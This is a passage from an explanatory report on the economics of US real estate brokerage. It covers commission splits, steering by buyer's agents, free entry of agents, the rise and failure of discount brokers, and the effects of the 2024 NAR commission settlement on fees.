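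They attribute the loss to the agent's incentives. Under the terms in the earlier example, holding out for another $10,000 brings the seller's side an extra $250, of which the agent keeps $175. Few people would spend another three weekends on open houses for that, and an agent gains far more by closing quickly and moving on to the next client. Earlier research by Levitt and Syverson similarly found that agents selling their own homes waited about nine days longer and got nearly 4% more than owners of comparable houses.

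After an early draft circulated on the campus in late 2006, the share of sellers using agents fell from 59.5% that year to 28.6% in 2007. This suggests that some sellers had simply assumed that agents paid for themselves. But the campus averaged fewer than thirty advertised sales a year, so the drop reflects the choices of a small number of people.

The price estimates have weaknesses too. The 5.9% figure is only marginally significant (a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten if agents had no effect), though the evidence for the larger estimates is stronger. Agents could do little to widen the search for a buyer, since the university decides who may buy. Bernheim and Meer replied that buyers' agents do most of the work of finding buyers, and that an owner could still pay them. That reply is reasonable where the owner can reach those agents, which in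 most towns means using the MLS. Bernheim and Meer did not claim that their percentages applied to the rest of the country.

### Why the gap in NAR's survey is not the agent's contribution

In NAR's 2025 survey, the typical home sold with an agent went for $425,000 and the typical home sold by its owner for $360,000. The $65,000 difference, about 18%, may not be what an agent adds, though NAR has encouraged that reading before. It once reported on its website a 16% gap from the 2005 survey and added that the types of homes sold did not differ significantly.

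The comparison has the same flaw as the 43% gap at Stanford, which was close to the 37% gap that NAR published in 2002. If a town had only $500,000 houses and $250,000 houses, and agents had no effect on price, the average prices could still differ. They would be $425,000 for sales with agents and $360,000 for sales by owners if the expensive houses made up 70% of the first group and 44% of the second. NAR reports medians, but they can be distorted in the same way.

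There are good reasons to expect such a mixture. NAR figures from the early 2000s showed that people who sold without an agent tended to be older and less wealthy. In early 2004, 44% of the homes sold by owners never went on the open market, because the buyer and seller already knew each other. A parent selling to a daughter may not want the highest price. Agents earn more from expensive houses, so they have reason to pursue them. In Madison, where the owners' site attracted a broad range of ordinary houses, the raw price gap went the other way.

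A fair comparison would also subtract the agent's fee. An agent who charges 5% has to raise the price by 5.26% for the seller to break even, and neither study found a gain anywhere near that large. However, owners in both places had a good way to advertise, which most American towns lack. An owner whose only advertising is a yard sign might well get a lower price. In that case, part of the price gap would be real, because the agent provides access to buyers through the MLS.

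### What the web changed

Home searches moved to the web, as Baen and Guttery had expected, but the web has helped less with the decisions that follow, starting with the price. Zillow publishes a free estimate for most homes, the Zestimate, using an automated valuation model, which is software that estimates a home's price from recorded features and past sales. In 2025 its median error was 1.8% for homes already for sale and 7.2% for the rest. The first figure overstates the software's accuracy, because the software can draw on the asking price, which an agent has usually helped to set. The second figure applies to an owner deciding what to ask. On a $400,000 house, 7.2% is $28,800, which is more than both agents' commissions combined, and half of the estimates miss by more than that. An owner can hire an appraiser for much less than a commission, though few seem to think of it.

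People also continued to handle negotiation. Studies of Madison and Stanford suggest that owners, at least there, can negotiate about as well as the agents they might have hired. Most sellers still hire an agent. Some want to avoid the work, and some are probably paying for reassurance, since they may sell a house only two or three times in their lives and a mistake could cost them tens of thousands of dollars. Neither study measured reassurance directly, and the best evidence for it is that people kept paying agents when a $150 alternative was available.

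Owners who sell without an agent still have to deal with buyers' agents. About nine in ten buyers have one, so an owner who refuses to deal with agents can sell to only a small part of the market. Portals showed photographs and asking prices to millions of people, but until 2024 the usual way to attract buyers' agents was still to offer them compensation in the MLS.

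## How commissions are split and why discount brokers stayed small

Until 2024, NAR's rules required a listing agent who put a house in the MLS to offer the buyer's agent a stated amount of compensation, which could be as little as one cent. The listing brokerage made the same offer to every MLS member before anyone knew who the buyer would be, and paid it out of the commission the seller had agreed to.

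Brokers split commissions long before they had databases. The first code of ethics of NAR's predecessor, adopted in 1913, required members to charge "the regular real estate commission" of their local board and divide it equally with any member who produced a buyer (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2017, *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*). Splitting the fee made it harder for a buyer and seller to meet through brokers and then avoid paying them. The typical rate in Boston rose from 2.5% in the 1920s to 5% by 1940, and 5% was still the most common rate when the paper was written.

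Under this arrangement, someone else set the pay of a buyer's agent. Agents could look up the offer on every house, but MLS rules kept the figures from buyers and sellers, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. NAR's code also barred buyer's agents from using a purchase offer to change the amount, so an agent willing to work for 1.5% couldn't make a client's bid more attractive by asking for less. Agents could rebate part of the commission to the buyer, but few did, and some states banned rebates.

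Buyers who went without an agent often saved nothing. In 2023 a lawyer named Jim Xiao helped his parents buy two new houses in Augusta, Georgia, without one. He asked for a credit equal to the 2.5% that a buyer's agent would have received, but the listing agent kept the full 5%, Michigan Public reported. This lack of savings probably did more to keep buyers using agents than the size of the fee. People who had found a house online and could have managed alone were already paying for an agent through the price, so they had little reason not to use one.

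### A 2.5% offer and a 1% offer

Suppose two similar houses on the same street would each sell for $400,000. Both owners pay 2.5% to their own listing side, but one offers the buyer's side 2.5% and the other offers 1%. With the same 30% brokerage share as in the earlier example, the sales work out like this:

| On a $400,000 sale | Offer of 2.5% | Offer of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | $400,000 | $400,000 |
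| Listing side receives | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Buyer's side receives | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Buyer's agent keeps | $7,000 | $2,800 |
| Seller keeps, before other costs | $380,000 | $386,000 |

The buyer pays the same for either house and has no reason to care about the commission offer, but the buyer's agent earns $4,200 more if the buyer picks the first one. The agent can encourage that choice without lying, by showing the first house on Saturday morning and the second late in the week, or by saying a little more about the second one's old roof.

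The second seller gains $6,000 if the house sells as quickly and for as much as its neighbor. It may well not, because about nine in ten buyers use an agent, and those agents can prefer houses that pay them more. The listing agent will usually recommend the customary offer, because the listing side earns its $10,000 only if the house sells and gets none of the $6,000 the seller saves. If every owner in town offered 1%, buyer's agents would have no better-paid houses to prefer and all the sellers would save, but the first owners to try it risk a slower sale or a lower price.

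Some buyers had their own reason to avoid the second house, apart from any steering by a self-interested agent. They had signed agreements promising their agent a certain fee, so they would have owed the missing $6,000 themselves.

### Low offers in the Boston area

Barwick and colleagues looked for the effect of low offers in MLS records of 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Each record included the rate that the seller's side offered the buyer's agent. The rate was 2.5% on 59% of the listings and 2% on another 31%. They counted anything under 2.5% as low, so the comparison is mostly between commissions of $10,000 and $8,000 on a $400,000 house, a much smaller gap than in the table above.

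In the simplest comparison, listings with low commission offers were 9 percentage points less likely to sell than others in the same area and year. Some of that gap could come from worse houses, so Barwick and colleagues compared the same house at different times, using 344,832 listings of properties that had come on the market more than once. About a third of those properties had carried both a low offer and a higher one. Patient owners may also have chosen low fees and been willing to wait for a high price, so the researchers accounted for how far each asking price was above the price predicted from the house's features. They also controlled for the record of the listing agent and firm.

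With all of these controls, a low offer reduced the chance of a sale by 5 percentage points. Overall, 65% of listings sold. Homes with low offers that did sell took about eight days (12%) longer and went for almost the same price.

Listing agents might have worked less hard for a smaller fee. Barwick and colleagues therefore compared listings by the same agent, in the same year and of the same property type, whose listing-side commissions would have been within $500 of each other. For example, a $500,000 house at 2% and a $400,000 house at 2.5% both bring in $10,000, so the listing agent has the same reason to sell each one. The 5-point gap remained, and it was larger for new independent firms, which depend more on other agents' cooperation, and in neighborhoods where more listings offered 2.5% or more.

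This is good evidence that low commission offers discourage buyer's agents, although nobody recorded which houses the agents showed their clients. The data also end in 2011, and the effect may have shrunk since then because buyers now arrive with a list of houses from a portal, which makes it harder for an agent to keep quiet about one.

The average seller saved more from a low commission rate than they lost from the slower sale. Barwick and colleagues calculated that cutting the total commission by one percentage point saved $4,790 on the average house, which sold for $479,000. Houses with a low rate took 20 days longer to sell, counting from the first listing and including any later attempts. The researchers put the cost of owning a house at 5.3% of its value a year, so 20 days cost about $1,400. Owners who could wait and did eventually sell came out ahead. But a low rate also raised the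 chance of waiting six months or more by 5 percentage points, and six months cost $12,700. People who need the money from one house to buy the next can't easily take that risk, which may be why so few sellers offered low rates.

Many sellers probably never made the calculation. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) told federal regulators that 58% of recent buyers and sellers in a 2007 survey thought that the industry, agents or state law set commissions. In a 2013 NAR survey that Barwick and colleagues cite, only 3% of sellers called the commission the most important factor in choosing an agent.

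### Flat-fee agents and agents' own houses

Levitt and Syverson studied nearly 100,000 home sales around Chicago, including about 3,300 of agents' own homes, and found that agents got more for their own homes than for their clients'. This undercuts the usual argument that a percentage commission makes agents try for a higher price. The difference was greatest where agents knew much more than owners could, such as on streets where the houses differed a lot. Sellers who switched to a flat fee therefore had less to lose than they might have feared.

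In a second 2008 paper, Levitt and Syverson compared houses listed by flat-fee agents with houses listed by full-commission agents. Prices were about the same, but the flat-fee listings took longer to sell and were less likely to sell at all. Barwick and colleagues later found the same pattern in Boston. Other agents may have avoided the flat-fee listings, or flat-fee agents may have done less for their clients, and Levitt and Syverson's comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. The Boston study is stronger on this point because it holds the listing agent constant.

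Paying more for a supposedly better agent doesn't seem to get a better price. After NAR's 2024 settlement, HousingWire reported that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta had found that agents get very similar prices and very few consistently do better.

### High fees and more agents

Low offers explain why a seller might hesitate to pay less, but not why more than a million agents, most of whom would like more work, didn't cut their prices anyway. In *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?*, Hsieh and Moretti (2003) asked what happens to the extra commission income when house prices rise, the commission rate stays the same and almost anyone can become an agent.

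Their answer starts from the fee pool, all the commissions paid in a year:

F = S × P × c × a

Here S is the number of sales, P the average price, c the commission rate and a the share of sales that use an agent. If N agents divide the pool, the average agent earns F / N. Call the income that keeps a typical agent in the trade w, which is roughly what the same person could earn elsewhere. While agents earn more than w, newcomers take the licensing exam. While they earn less, some agents give up. The number stops changing when

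N = F / w

A town with 1,000 home sales a year at $400,000 each, all through agents at a 5% commission, generates $20 million a year in commissions. If an agent needs to bring in $100,000 of that to cover the brokerage's share, expenses and a living, the town will have 200 agents, or one for every five sales. If the average price then rises to $600,000, total commissions rise to $30 million and the town ends up with 300 agents, or one for every 3.3 sales. Sellers pay 50% more for the same service, and the typical agent earns no more than before.

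In *Applied Competitive Analysis*, a lecture note for economics students at MIT, Autor separates two effects of rising house prices. If no new agents entered the market, the higher fees would only move money from sellers to agents. The waste comes from new agents, who leave other work to share in the fees even though the town has no more houses to sell than before.

The equation also shows why the web did not bring the fall in agent numbers that Baen and Guttery forecast. The fee pool doesn't depend on how long a sale takes, so if software halves that time and the commission rate doesn't change, agents share the same money. Their work becomes easier, which if anything attracts more people. The number of agents falls only if sales, prices, the commission rate or the share of sales that use an agent falls, or if agents come to expect a higher income.

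Hsieh and Moretti tested the argument on 282 American metropolitan areas between 1980 and 1990. Hsieh (2005), in *The Tragedy of the Commission*, summarized the results with two cities. The last column here multiplies the figures out at a 6% commission:

| City and year | Typical house price | Sales per agent | Commission per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1980 | $100,000 | 6 | $36,000 |
| Minneapolis, 1980 | $100,000 | 7 | $42,000 |
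| Boston, 1990 | $200,000 | 3.3 | $39,600 |
| Minneapolis, 1990 | $100,000 | 6.6 | $39,600 |

House prices doubled in Boston, and sales per agent fell by almost half. Across all the cities, when housing became more expensive, the share of people working as agents rose, each agent sold fewer houses, and agents' real wages did not change. Hsieh estimated the waste in 1990 at $8.2 billion, about half of the $16 billion agents earned, using Athens, Georgia, as the benchmark for how productive agents could be.

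Buyers in cities with rising prices spent only slightly more time searching, and houses there sold faster, so it is hard to see how the extra agents helped their customers. Hsieh and Moretti could not completely rule out that agents in expensive cities gave better service, but Hsieh thought the extra agents were mostly looking for customers. His list of their activities includes cold calls, door-to-door canvassing, free pumpkins, and notepads with the agent's picture.

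Later work mostly supports the theory but finds weaker effects than it predicts. In *Real Estate Agent Earnings and Local Housing Prices*, Hirsch, Macpherson and Qu (2022) used surveys from 1996 to 2021 and found that agents in a city with 10% higher house prices earned about 3% more, while other workers there earned about 2% more. Agents would have earned about 10% more if high prices had not drawn more people into the trade, so entry seems to absorb most of the extra money but not quite all of it. In *The Costs of Free Entry*, Barwick and Pathak (2015) estimated that halving the commission rate in Greater Boston would lead each agent to sell 73% more houses. The simple equation predicts 100%, so their estimate also implies that the number of agents adjusts less than fully.

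NAR had 760,000 members in 2000 and 1,359,000 in 2018, while Americans bought about six million homes in each of those years, according to *Competition in the real estate brokerage industry* (Barwick and Wong, 2019). Sales per member therefore fell from about 7.9 to 4.4. In Boston, the median commission offered to buyer's agents was 2.5% in every year of that period, but their average payment rose from $6,370 to $14,500, a 54% increase after inflation.

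### Why agents with spare time didn't cut their prices

Agents rely on one another to bring buyers, which can discourage even an agent with four sales a year from offering a lower rate to win more clients. Barwick and Wong found that the busiest tenth of agents in eastern Massachusetts took part in 81% of completed sales. An agent who annoys those agents by undercutting them may find that few of them bring buyers.

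Hatfield, Lowery and Kominers modeled this as a repeated game, in which the same players meet again and again. Brokers first post their prices and then decide whom to work with. Because competing brokers are also business partners, they can cooperate less with anyone who posts a low price, which can keep prices well above the competitive level no matter how many brokers there are.

The evidence of actual retaliation is weaker, but it points the same way. In a 2014 survey of 503 agents that Barwick and colleagues cite, half agreed that some brokers don't compete on commissions because they fear retaliation. In the Boston records, firms that had listed many houses at low commission rates in the previous three years had a harder time selling their current listings. Larger firms brought buyers to fewer houses with low commission offers than smaller firms did. Low offers reduced the chance of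 a sale by 5 percentage points, and Barwick and colleagues estimated that the reluctance of the six biggest chains could account for about 2 of those points. New firms that started with low commissions were also less likely to grow large than those that started with high ones.

### Foxtons, Redfin, Purplebricks and REX

Some investor-backed companies tried to undercut the customary commission anyway. The AEI-Brookings Joint Center (2005), a group that studied regulation, noted a series of press reports about new discount brokers on and off the internet. One of the larger ones was Foxtons, a New Jersey firm named after a London estate agency whose founder had invested in it. It offered to sell houses around New York for as little as 2% of the price, paid its agents salaries and advertised heavily. A 2% commission left little to offer a buyer's agent, so Foxtons had to find many of the buyers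 itself. It grew to several hundred employees during the housing boom, dismissed nearly all of them in September 2007 and filed for bankruptcy the next month.

Redfin lasted much longer. It began as a map of homes for sale in Seattle and became a brokerage in 2006. Its agents were employees with salaries and bonuses, while most agents in the trade were independent contractors. Buyers found houses on Redfin's website and at first got back about two-thirds of the buyer's side of the commission. Sellers paid a low listing fee, which in later years was typically 1.5%, or 1% if they also bought through Redfin. On the $400,000 house, a 1.5% fee comes to $6,000 instead of $10,000, not including the buyer's agent's commission.

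Investors valued Redfin at about $10 billion when its stock peaked in early 2021, but it never handled more than about 0.8% of American home sales by value. It lost money buying and reselling houses for a few years, and it lost money overall in every year from its 2017 stock market debut through 2024. By then it had abandoned much of its original model, ending the rebates in late 2022 and moving its agents from salaries to a share of commissions in 2024. Rocket, a mortgage company, bought it in July 2025 for $1.75 billion.

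Purplebricks, the best-known online estate agent in Britain, entered the American market in Los Angeles in 2017 with a flat fee of $3,200, which sellers owed whether or not the house sold. Most sellers still had to pay a buyer's agent. If that agent received 2.5%, the owner of a $400,000 house would have paid $13,200 in total, instead of $20,000 with two agents at 2.5% each. The company left the United States in 2019. In Britain its stock market value had passed £1 billion in 2017, but in 2023 it sold its business to a rival, Strike, for £1.

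REX went furthest in trying to do without the buyer's agent. It started in California in the mid-2010s, charged about 2% to 2.5%, and kept its houses off the MLS so that its sellers would not have to offer compensation to a buyer's agent. It looked for buyers through online advertising and the portals, which worked only while the portals displayed its houses alongside everyone else's. In January 2021 Zillow began taking its listings directly from the MLSs. Many of them barred mixing their listings with others, so Zillow moved REX's houses to a separate tab. REX sued Zillow and NAR that March and stopped selling homes in 2022. The judge dismissed its antitrust claims before trial, and a jury decided the rest in Zillow's favor in 2023.

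Smaller firms still offer flat fees. ShopProp, which operates in nine states, charged $7,995 to represent the buyer of a $10.2 million house in Atherton, California, and gave him a $247,000 rebate, Michigan Public reported. Its chief executive said the business was growing about 26% a year on average. Because the firm depends on volume, it limits its service, and its standard package for sellers includes only two open houses.

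### Steering and the other causes

The four firms differed in how much steering could hurt them. REX offered buyer's agents nothing through the MLS and Foxtons had little to offer them, so steering could hurt both badly. Redfin's sellers commonly offered the usual rate. Redfin also had full access to the MLS, and after the 2008 settlement between the Justice Department and NAR, other brokers couldn't legally keep their listings off its website. Some agents disliked Redfin and may have been unhelpful to its buyers, but steering cannot be the main reason such a well-known firm stayed below 1% of the market.

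The cost of finding customers is a likely reason discount brokers stayed small. In the earlier example, an enquiry from a portal was worth at most $500 to the agent. A broker who gives half of the commission back to the buyer can pay at most $250 for the same enquiry, and will lose it to an agent on full commission. Discount firms also can't rely on low prices to attract customers, because most sellers contact only one agent, often one they already know. Redfin complained that the large real estate portals, unlike travel or finance sites, do not encourage people to compare agents' prices, and that some portal operators opposed low-fee brokerages. Redfin's own search site brought it customers without the expense of buying enquiries, which is probably why it survived for so long.

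Paying agents salaries made the discount brokers' thin margins riskier. Sales of existing homes in the US fell by about a third between 2021 and 2023. At a traditional brokerage, the agents bear most of the loss, because the firm doesn't pay people who sell nothing. This is why a smaller fee pool in the free-entry equation reduces the number of agents at almost no cost to the brokerages. Redfin had to keep paying its employees or lay them off, and it went through several rounds of layoffs. Foxtons had the same problem in 2007.

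These causes also reinforce one another. A firm that charges less needs more sales to cover its costs, and getting them takes either more advertising or more cooperation from rivals. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to any of the four failures, and there may be too few firms to do so.

### Lower fees in Britain

Britain offers a partial test, because buyers there rarely have their own agent. The seller hires an estate agent, who advertises the house, shows it to buyers and negotiates with them directly. When buyers do hire an agent, they usually pay the fee themselves. Sellers' agents don't offer compensation to buyers' agents, so there is no steering of the American kind. Britain also doesn't license estate agents.

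British sellers pay far lower fees, typically less than 2%, according to Barwick and Wong. They report that the United States had the third-highest rate among 32 countries in surveys from both 2002 and 2015. On the $400,000 house, the British fee would be under $8,000, compared with $20,000 in the United States. Most of the difference is the American seller's payment to a second agent. The American listing side alone gets $10,000, not much more than a British agent receives for dealing with both parties.

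Yet most British sellers still hire an agent, partly because Rightmove, the largest British portal, accepts listings from agents but not from private owners. But Purplebricks and other online agents could list houses on Rightmove for a flat fee of around £1,000, and they never won a tenth of the market. Steering could not have been the reason. Some sellers may have disliked owing the fee even if the house didn't sell. The saving was also smaller than an American seller could have made, because the ordinary British fee was 1% to 2%.

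### Protection or service

The National Association of Realtors says agents survive because people value what they do, and in 2005 comments to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission it called the industry "extremely competitive". The opposing view is that agents survive because their own rules protect them. *Two-sided platforms and the 6 percent real estate broker commission* (Grochulski and Wang, 2025) presents a strong version of this view. In its model, brokers run the only marketplace for homes. They attract nearly all the buyers with small giveaways and exclusive contracts, then charge sellers as much as it would cost them to move away and keep the house. The model probably overstates brokers' power because it leaves out owners who sell on their own, which is how a quarter of sellers in Madison were starting by 2004.

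Barwick and Wong found almost no sign that better service cost more in eastern Massachusetts, although it should if people were paying for service. An agent with four more years of experience charged a rate only 0.004 percentage points higher, and houses that were easier to sell did not carry lower rates. Such uniform rates are hard to explain without the offers of compensation and the fear of annoying other agents.

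But the rules alone don't explain why agents have stayed in business, because British sellers still use agents without those rules. The comparison suggests that sellers want an agent for the service, while American rules and customs have kept its price high. The evidence that buyers want an agent is weaker. Nine in ten American buyers use one, but few British buyers do, and until recently American buyers got the service without a separate bill. Since August 2024, buyers who work with a Realtor have had to agree to the fee in writing, which will test whether they still want an agent.

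## The 2024 change to commission rules

In August 2024, NAR gave up its commission rules to settle a lawsuit that began in 2019. If those rules were keeping agents' fees high, fees should have fallen afterward.

### The Sitzer/Burnett case

In 2019 a group of home sellers sued NAR and several large brokerage companies in federal court in Kansas City, Missouri, in a case known as Sitzer/Burnett. The sellers objected to the rule that a listing agent who used the MLS had to offer compensation to the buyer's agent. They argued that the rule made them pay someone who was bargaining against them, and that fear of steering kept the offers close to the customary rate. NAR answered that commissions were negotiable and that the arrangement helped buyers who were short of cash.

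In October 2023 the jury sided with the sellers and ordered NAR, HomeServices of America and Keller Williams to pay $1.78 billion, which antitrust law would have tripled. NAR settled in March 2024, agreeing to pay $418 million and change its rules. HomeServices, a Berkshire Hathaway company, settled for $250 million. According to Stempel (2026), in *US appeals court upholds big real estate settlement despite class members’ objections*, payments from other brokerages brought the total to more than $1 billion, of which $333 million went to legal fees. The settlement covers tens of millions of people. If only 20 million of them had shared the rest equally, each would have received less than $40.

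Objectors appealed, but the federal Eighth Circuit appeals court upheld the settlement on August 19, 2026. One objector, the law professor Monestier, complained that the trial judge had ignored the Justice Department's concerns. The appeals judges said the trial judge had addressed them at a hearing, according to Williams (2026), in *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga*. A lawyer for some objectors said they might go to the Supreme Court. The Eighth Circuit also affirmed a further $110.6 million in settlements, according to Asbury (2026), in *Eighth Circuit affirms $110.6M in real estate settlements*. A separate proposed class action against Berkshire Hathaway Energy, the parent of HomeServices, continues.

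Home buyers also sued, arguing that they had paid the inflated commissions through the price of the house. In the main case, Tuccori in Chicago, NAR agreed to pay $52.25 million, and deals with other companies brought the total above $120 million. The judge gave preliminary approval in May 2026 and set the final hearing for November 2 (Han, 2026, *NAR homebuyer commission settlement hearing set for Nov. 2*). Several retired judges formally protested the procedure, which they said let companies join a cheap settlement to escape other suits (McGuire, 2026, *Several Retired Judges File to Formally Protest Tuccori Settlement Procedure*). A Florida judge paused a similar buyers' case while the Chicago court decides.

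### What changed on August 17, 2024

Since that date, listing agents may no longer put an offer of compensation in the MLS, but they may still make one by phone, by text or on their own firm's website. In McCombs School of Business' *Settlement Could Lower Cost of Buying a Home*, the economist John Hatfield notes that the settlement does not directly limit commissions.

Under the other rule, the agreement that buyers sign before touring a home with a Realtor must state the agent's fee as a definite amount or rate and say that fees are negotiable. The agent may not collect more than the stated fee from anyone. This cap weakens the motive for steering. In the earlier example, an agent gained $4,200 by selling the house that offered 2.5% instead of the one that offered 1%. An agent whose client has signed for 2.5% now earns the same on either house, unless they change the agreement. However,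 every buyer who has signed, not just some, now has to worry about the $6,000 shortfall on the second house.

Compliance was uneven at first. RISMedia, a trade news publisher, surveyed 1,331 agents and brokers between September 17 and October 7, 2024. Only 57% said they had signed an agreement with every buyer since the rule took effect, up from 47% in the previous year, and 23% had signed none. Some of these agents don't belong to NAR, so the rule doesn't bind them. Alabama has since passed a law that bars anyone from requiring an agreement before a tour.

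### Forecasts of a collapse

Shortly before the verdict in October 2023, analysts at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods estimated that the roughly $100 billion Americans paid in commissions each year could fall by about 30%. When NAR settled, analysts at another bank, TD Cowen, expected a drop of 25% to 50%. Jason Oppenheim, who runs a luxury brokerage in Los Angeles, said the change could amount to "armageddon" (The Real Deal, 2025). In *Nearly Two Years After the NAR Settlement, Compensation Hasn't Changed Much*, Doyle (2026) admitted having worried that buyers would soon have to pay their agents out of pocket.

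Economists made more conditional forecasts. Gi Heung Kim of Boston College modeled "decoupling", in which the seller's commission no longer includes the buyer's agent's pay and the market sets each fee. According to Williams (2025), Kim's 2025 paper predicted that commission rates would fall 53% in the long term and that buyers would receive part of the saving through lower house prices. *NAR Settlement, House Prices, and Consumer Welfare* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2024) predicted instead that lower commissions would raise prices, because a house that will be cheaper to sell later is worth more now. Most of the gain would then go to people who already own a house. Both results assume a large fall in fees or a full separation of the two payments, so neither predicts the effect of a ban on displaying offers.

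Forecasts of agent numbers were vaguer. *Commissions and Omissions*, a Federal Reserve note (Banerjee and Paciorek, 2025), cited news reports that many agents were thinking of leaving. NAR's membership fell, but the decline began before the verdict. In an early 2026 survey of 213 agents, 92% expected to stay in the business for at least three more years (Inman, 2026). Most of them had already been agents for at least eight years, so their answers are a poor guide to what newcomers will do.

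### What buyer's agents have earned since

The most consistent data comes from Redfin, which averages buyer's agent commissions on closed sales each quarter. The dollar figures here apply Redfin's rates to the $400,000 house.

| Quarter | Average rate | On $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 (settlement announced) | 2.43% | $9,720 |
| Q2 2024 | 2.38% | $9,520 |
| Q3 2024 (rules take effect) | 2.36% | $9,440 |
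| Q4 2024 | 2.37% | $9,480 |
| Q1 2025 | 2.40% | $9,600 |
| Q2 2025 | 2.43% | $9,720 |
| Q3 2025 | 2.42% | $9,680 |

The whole movement is worth $280. A cut of 25% to 50% would have left the buyer's side with somewhere between $4,860 and $7,290.

Most of the small drop also came before the new rules. The rate had already fallen by 0.05 of the total 0.07 percentage points in the second quarter of 2024, and many third-quarter sales closed before August 17 or under contracts signed before then. Redfin's *Buyer’s Agent Commissions Tick Up to Pre-NAR Settlement Levels* attributes the dip partly to publicity that had taught sellers they could negotiate, an explanation that fits the dates better than the rules do.

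Cheaper houses account for the rebound. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the average commission on homes under $500,000 rose from 2.45% to 2.52%, while on homes of $1 million or more it fell from 2.24% to 2.22%.

The evidence for 2026 is mostly surveys of agents. The data firm Cotality and the newsletter ResiClub surveyed 213 agents in February and March, and Inman reported that about two-thirds had seen no significant shift in commissions since the settlement. Lance Lambert, ResiClub's co-founder, called the results directional and said that a very big shift would have shown up in the sales data by now.

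### Why RISMedia found a bigger fall

RISMedia (2024) announced that commissions had fallen sharply after August 17. In its later figures, buyer's agents with less than ten years' experience reported an average of 2.10% in the weeks after the change, compared with 2.33% for those with ten years or more. A year later, the newer agents' average had recovered by 0.47 percentage points, which RISMedia valued at $1,930 on a median-priced home.

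A fall and recovery that large would be easy to see in Redfin's data, and the RISMedia survey's timing probably explains much of the difference. Agents answered it about four to seven weeks after the rules changed. The typical Realtor completes nine transaction sides a year, so in that time many had finished one sale or none, and some may have reported what they were asking for instead of what they had been paid. The follow-up survey covered 623 agents and a full year of work.

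The early survey still deserves some weight, because the fall was smallest in the Northeast (Meenan, 2024, *Commission Rates Drop After Settlement*), where the new rules changed practice least. Buyer agreements were already common there, and a major MLS in the region is independent of NAR. In the 2025 survey, buyer's agents' rates were still below their pre-settlement level by 0.02 points in the Northeast, 0.06 in the South, 0.10 in the West and 0.23 in the Midwest. If those figures are right, the rules had a real but modest effect.

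For the Federal Reserve note, Banerjee and Paciorek extracted the offers to buyer's agents from MLS records that cover about half of the country's listings. The average offer fell slowly, by about 0.011 percentage points a year, from about 3% in the late 1990s to about 2.7% by 2023. The data end there, so they don't show what happened after the settlement. Almost all of the decline disappeared once Banerjee and Paciorek accounted for house prices. They estimated that the doubling of prices since the mid-1990s had lowered the rate by about 0.2 points, probably because agents will accept a smaller percentage of a bigger sum.

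In *The Economic Effects of the 2024 NAR Settlement* (2025), Duarte and Zhang of Rice University planned to combine administrative data with a large survey of agents. According to Burdick (2025), in *More Unrepresented Buyers, More Experienced Agents*, they divided the revenue of Compass, a large brokerage, by the value of the homes it sold and got a rate of about 2.6%, which changed little after the settlement.

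| Series | What it covers | Buyer's agent's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Redfin | Closed sales of its own listings and its partner agents' deals, thousands a quarter | 2.42% (Q3 2025) |
| RISMedia | Agents' own reports | 2.10% rising to about 2.57% (newer agents only) |
| Banerjee and Paciorek | Offers in MLS listings, sold or not | About 2.7% (2023) |
| Duarte and Zhang | Compass revenue divided by sales value (both sides) | About 2.6% |

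The levels in this table can't be compared across series, and subtracting Redfin's 2.42% from the Fed's 2.7% would show a fall that never happened. Redfin leaves out most sales in which its own agents represented the buyer, so that its low fees don't lower the average, and its customers may not be typical. Only changes within a single series are much help in judging the effect of the rules.

### Offerpad's claim that fees went up

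In *Two Years After the Commission Shakeup, Real Estate Fees Went Up*, written for Offerpad's research team in June 2026, Acosta (2026) reported that fees had gone up since the settlement. Offerpad buys houses for cash and resells them. It competes with ordinary sales through agents, so high commissions make its offers look better.

The article contains no Offerpad data. The rise, from 2.36% to 2.42%, comes from Redfin's data and depends on starting at the lowest quarter. Measured from early 2024, before the publicity had its effect, the rate is flat. Acosta also used the Fed note to argue that rules like the new ones had already failed elsewhere. Banerjee and Paciorek found that requiring buyer agreements, which they could confirm in 15 states, had no detectable effect on offers of compensation. But sellers in those states were still advertising compensation in the MLS, so buyers who signed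 an agreement seldom faced a bill. Banerjee and Paciorek had no state where they could test a ban on the offers themselves.

The 2026 total of 5.70% for both agents comes from a February survey of 533 agents who receive referrals from Clever Real Estate. Clever's 2025 figure was 5.44%, up 0.12 points in a year, according to National Mortgage News' *Commission cuts stall as sellers stick to old ways* (2025). That rise is weak evidence of an increase, because another referral firm, FastExpert, surveyed 580 agents in early 2025 and got 5.57%, which differs from Clever's figure for the same year by 0.13 points. The state figures are weaker evidence still. All six New England states have the same rate, 5.57%, so Clever presumably filled in regional averages where it had too few agents.

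The cautious reading is that fees have hardly moved in either direction. That still contradicts nearly all the forecasts.

### Why sellers went on paying

Buyers can ask the seller to pay their agent as part of the purchase offer, and sellers have a good reason to agree. Suppose the buyer of the $400,000 house is putting 10% down and owes an agent $10,000. The seller could pay the agent, or cut the price by $10,000 and let the buyer pay.

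| | Seller pays the buyer's agent | Buyer pays, lower price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $400,000 | $390,000 |
| Listing side's 2.5% | $10,000 | $9,750 |
| Seller pays buyer's side | $10,000 | $0 |
| Seller keeps | $380,000 | $380,250 |
| Buyer's down payment and agent's fee | $40,000 | $49,000 |

The seller nets almost the same amount, but the buyer needs $9,000 less in cash because the mortgage in effect covers most of the fee. A buyer with little savings may be unable to buy on the second set of terms. This arrangement can continue without an MLS rule, provided the house appraises at the higher price.

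Agents' reports suggest that sellers mostly kept paying buyers' agents. Before the settlement, 86% of the agents RISMedia surveyed said the seller always paid the buyer's agent. That share was 71% just after the rules changed and 78% by summer 2025. As the first section noted, housing counselors gave the Consumer Federation of America a less favorable account, but they tend to see buyers with the least money and bargaining power.

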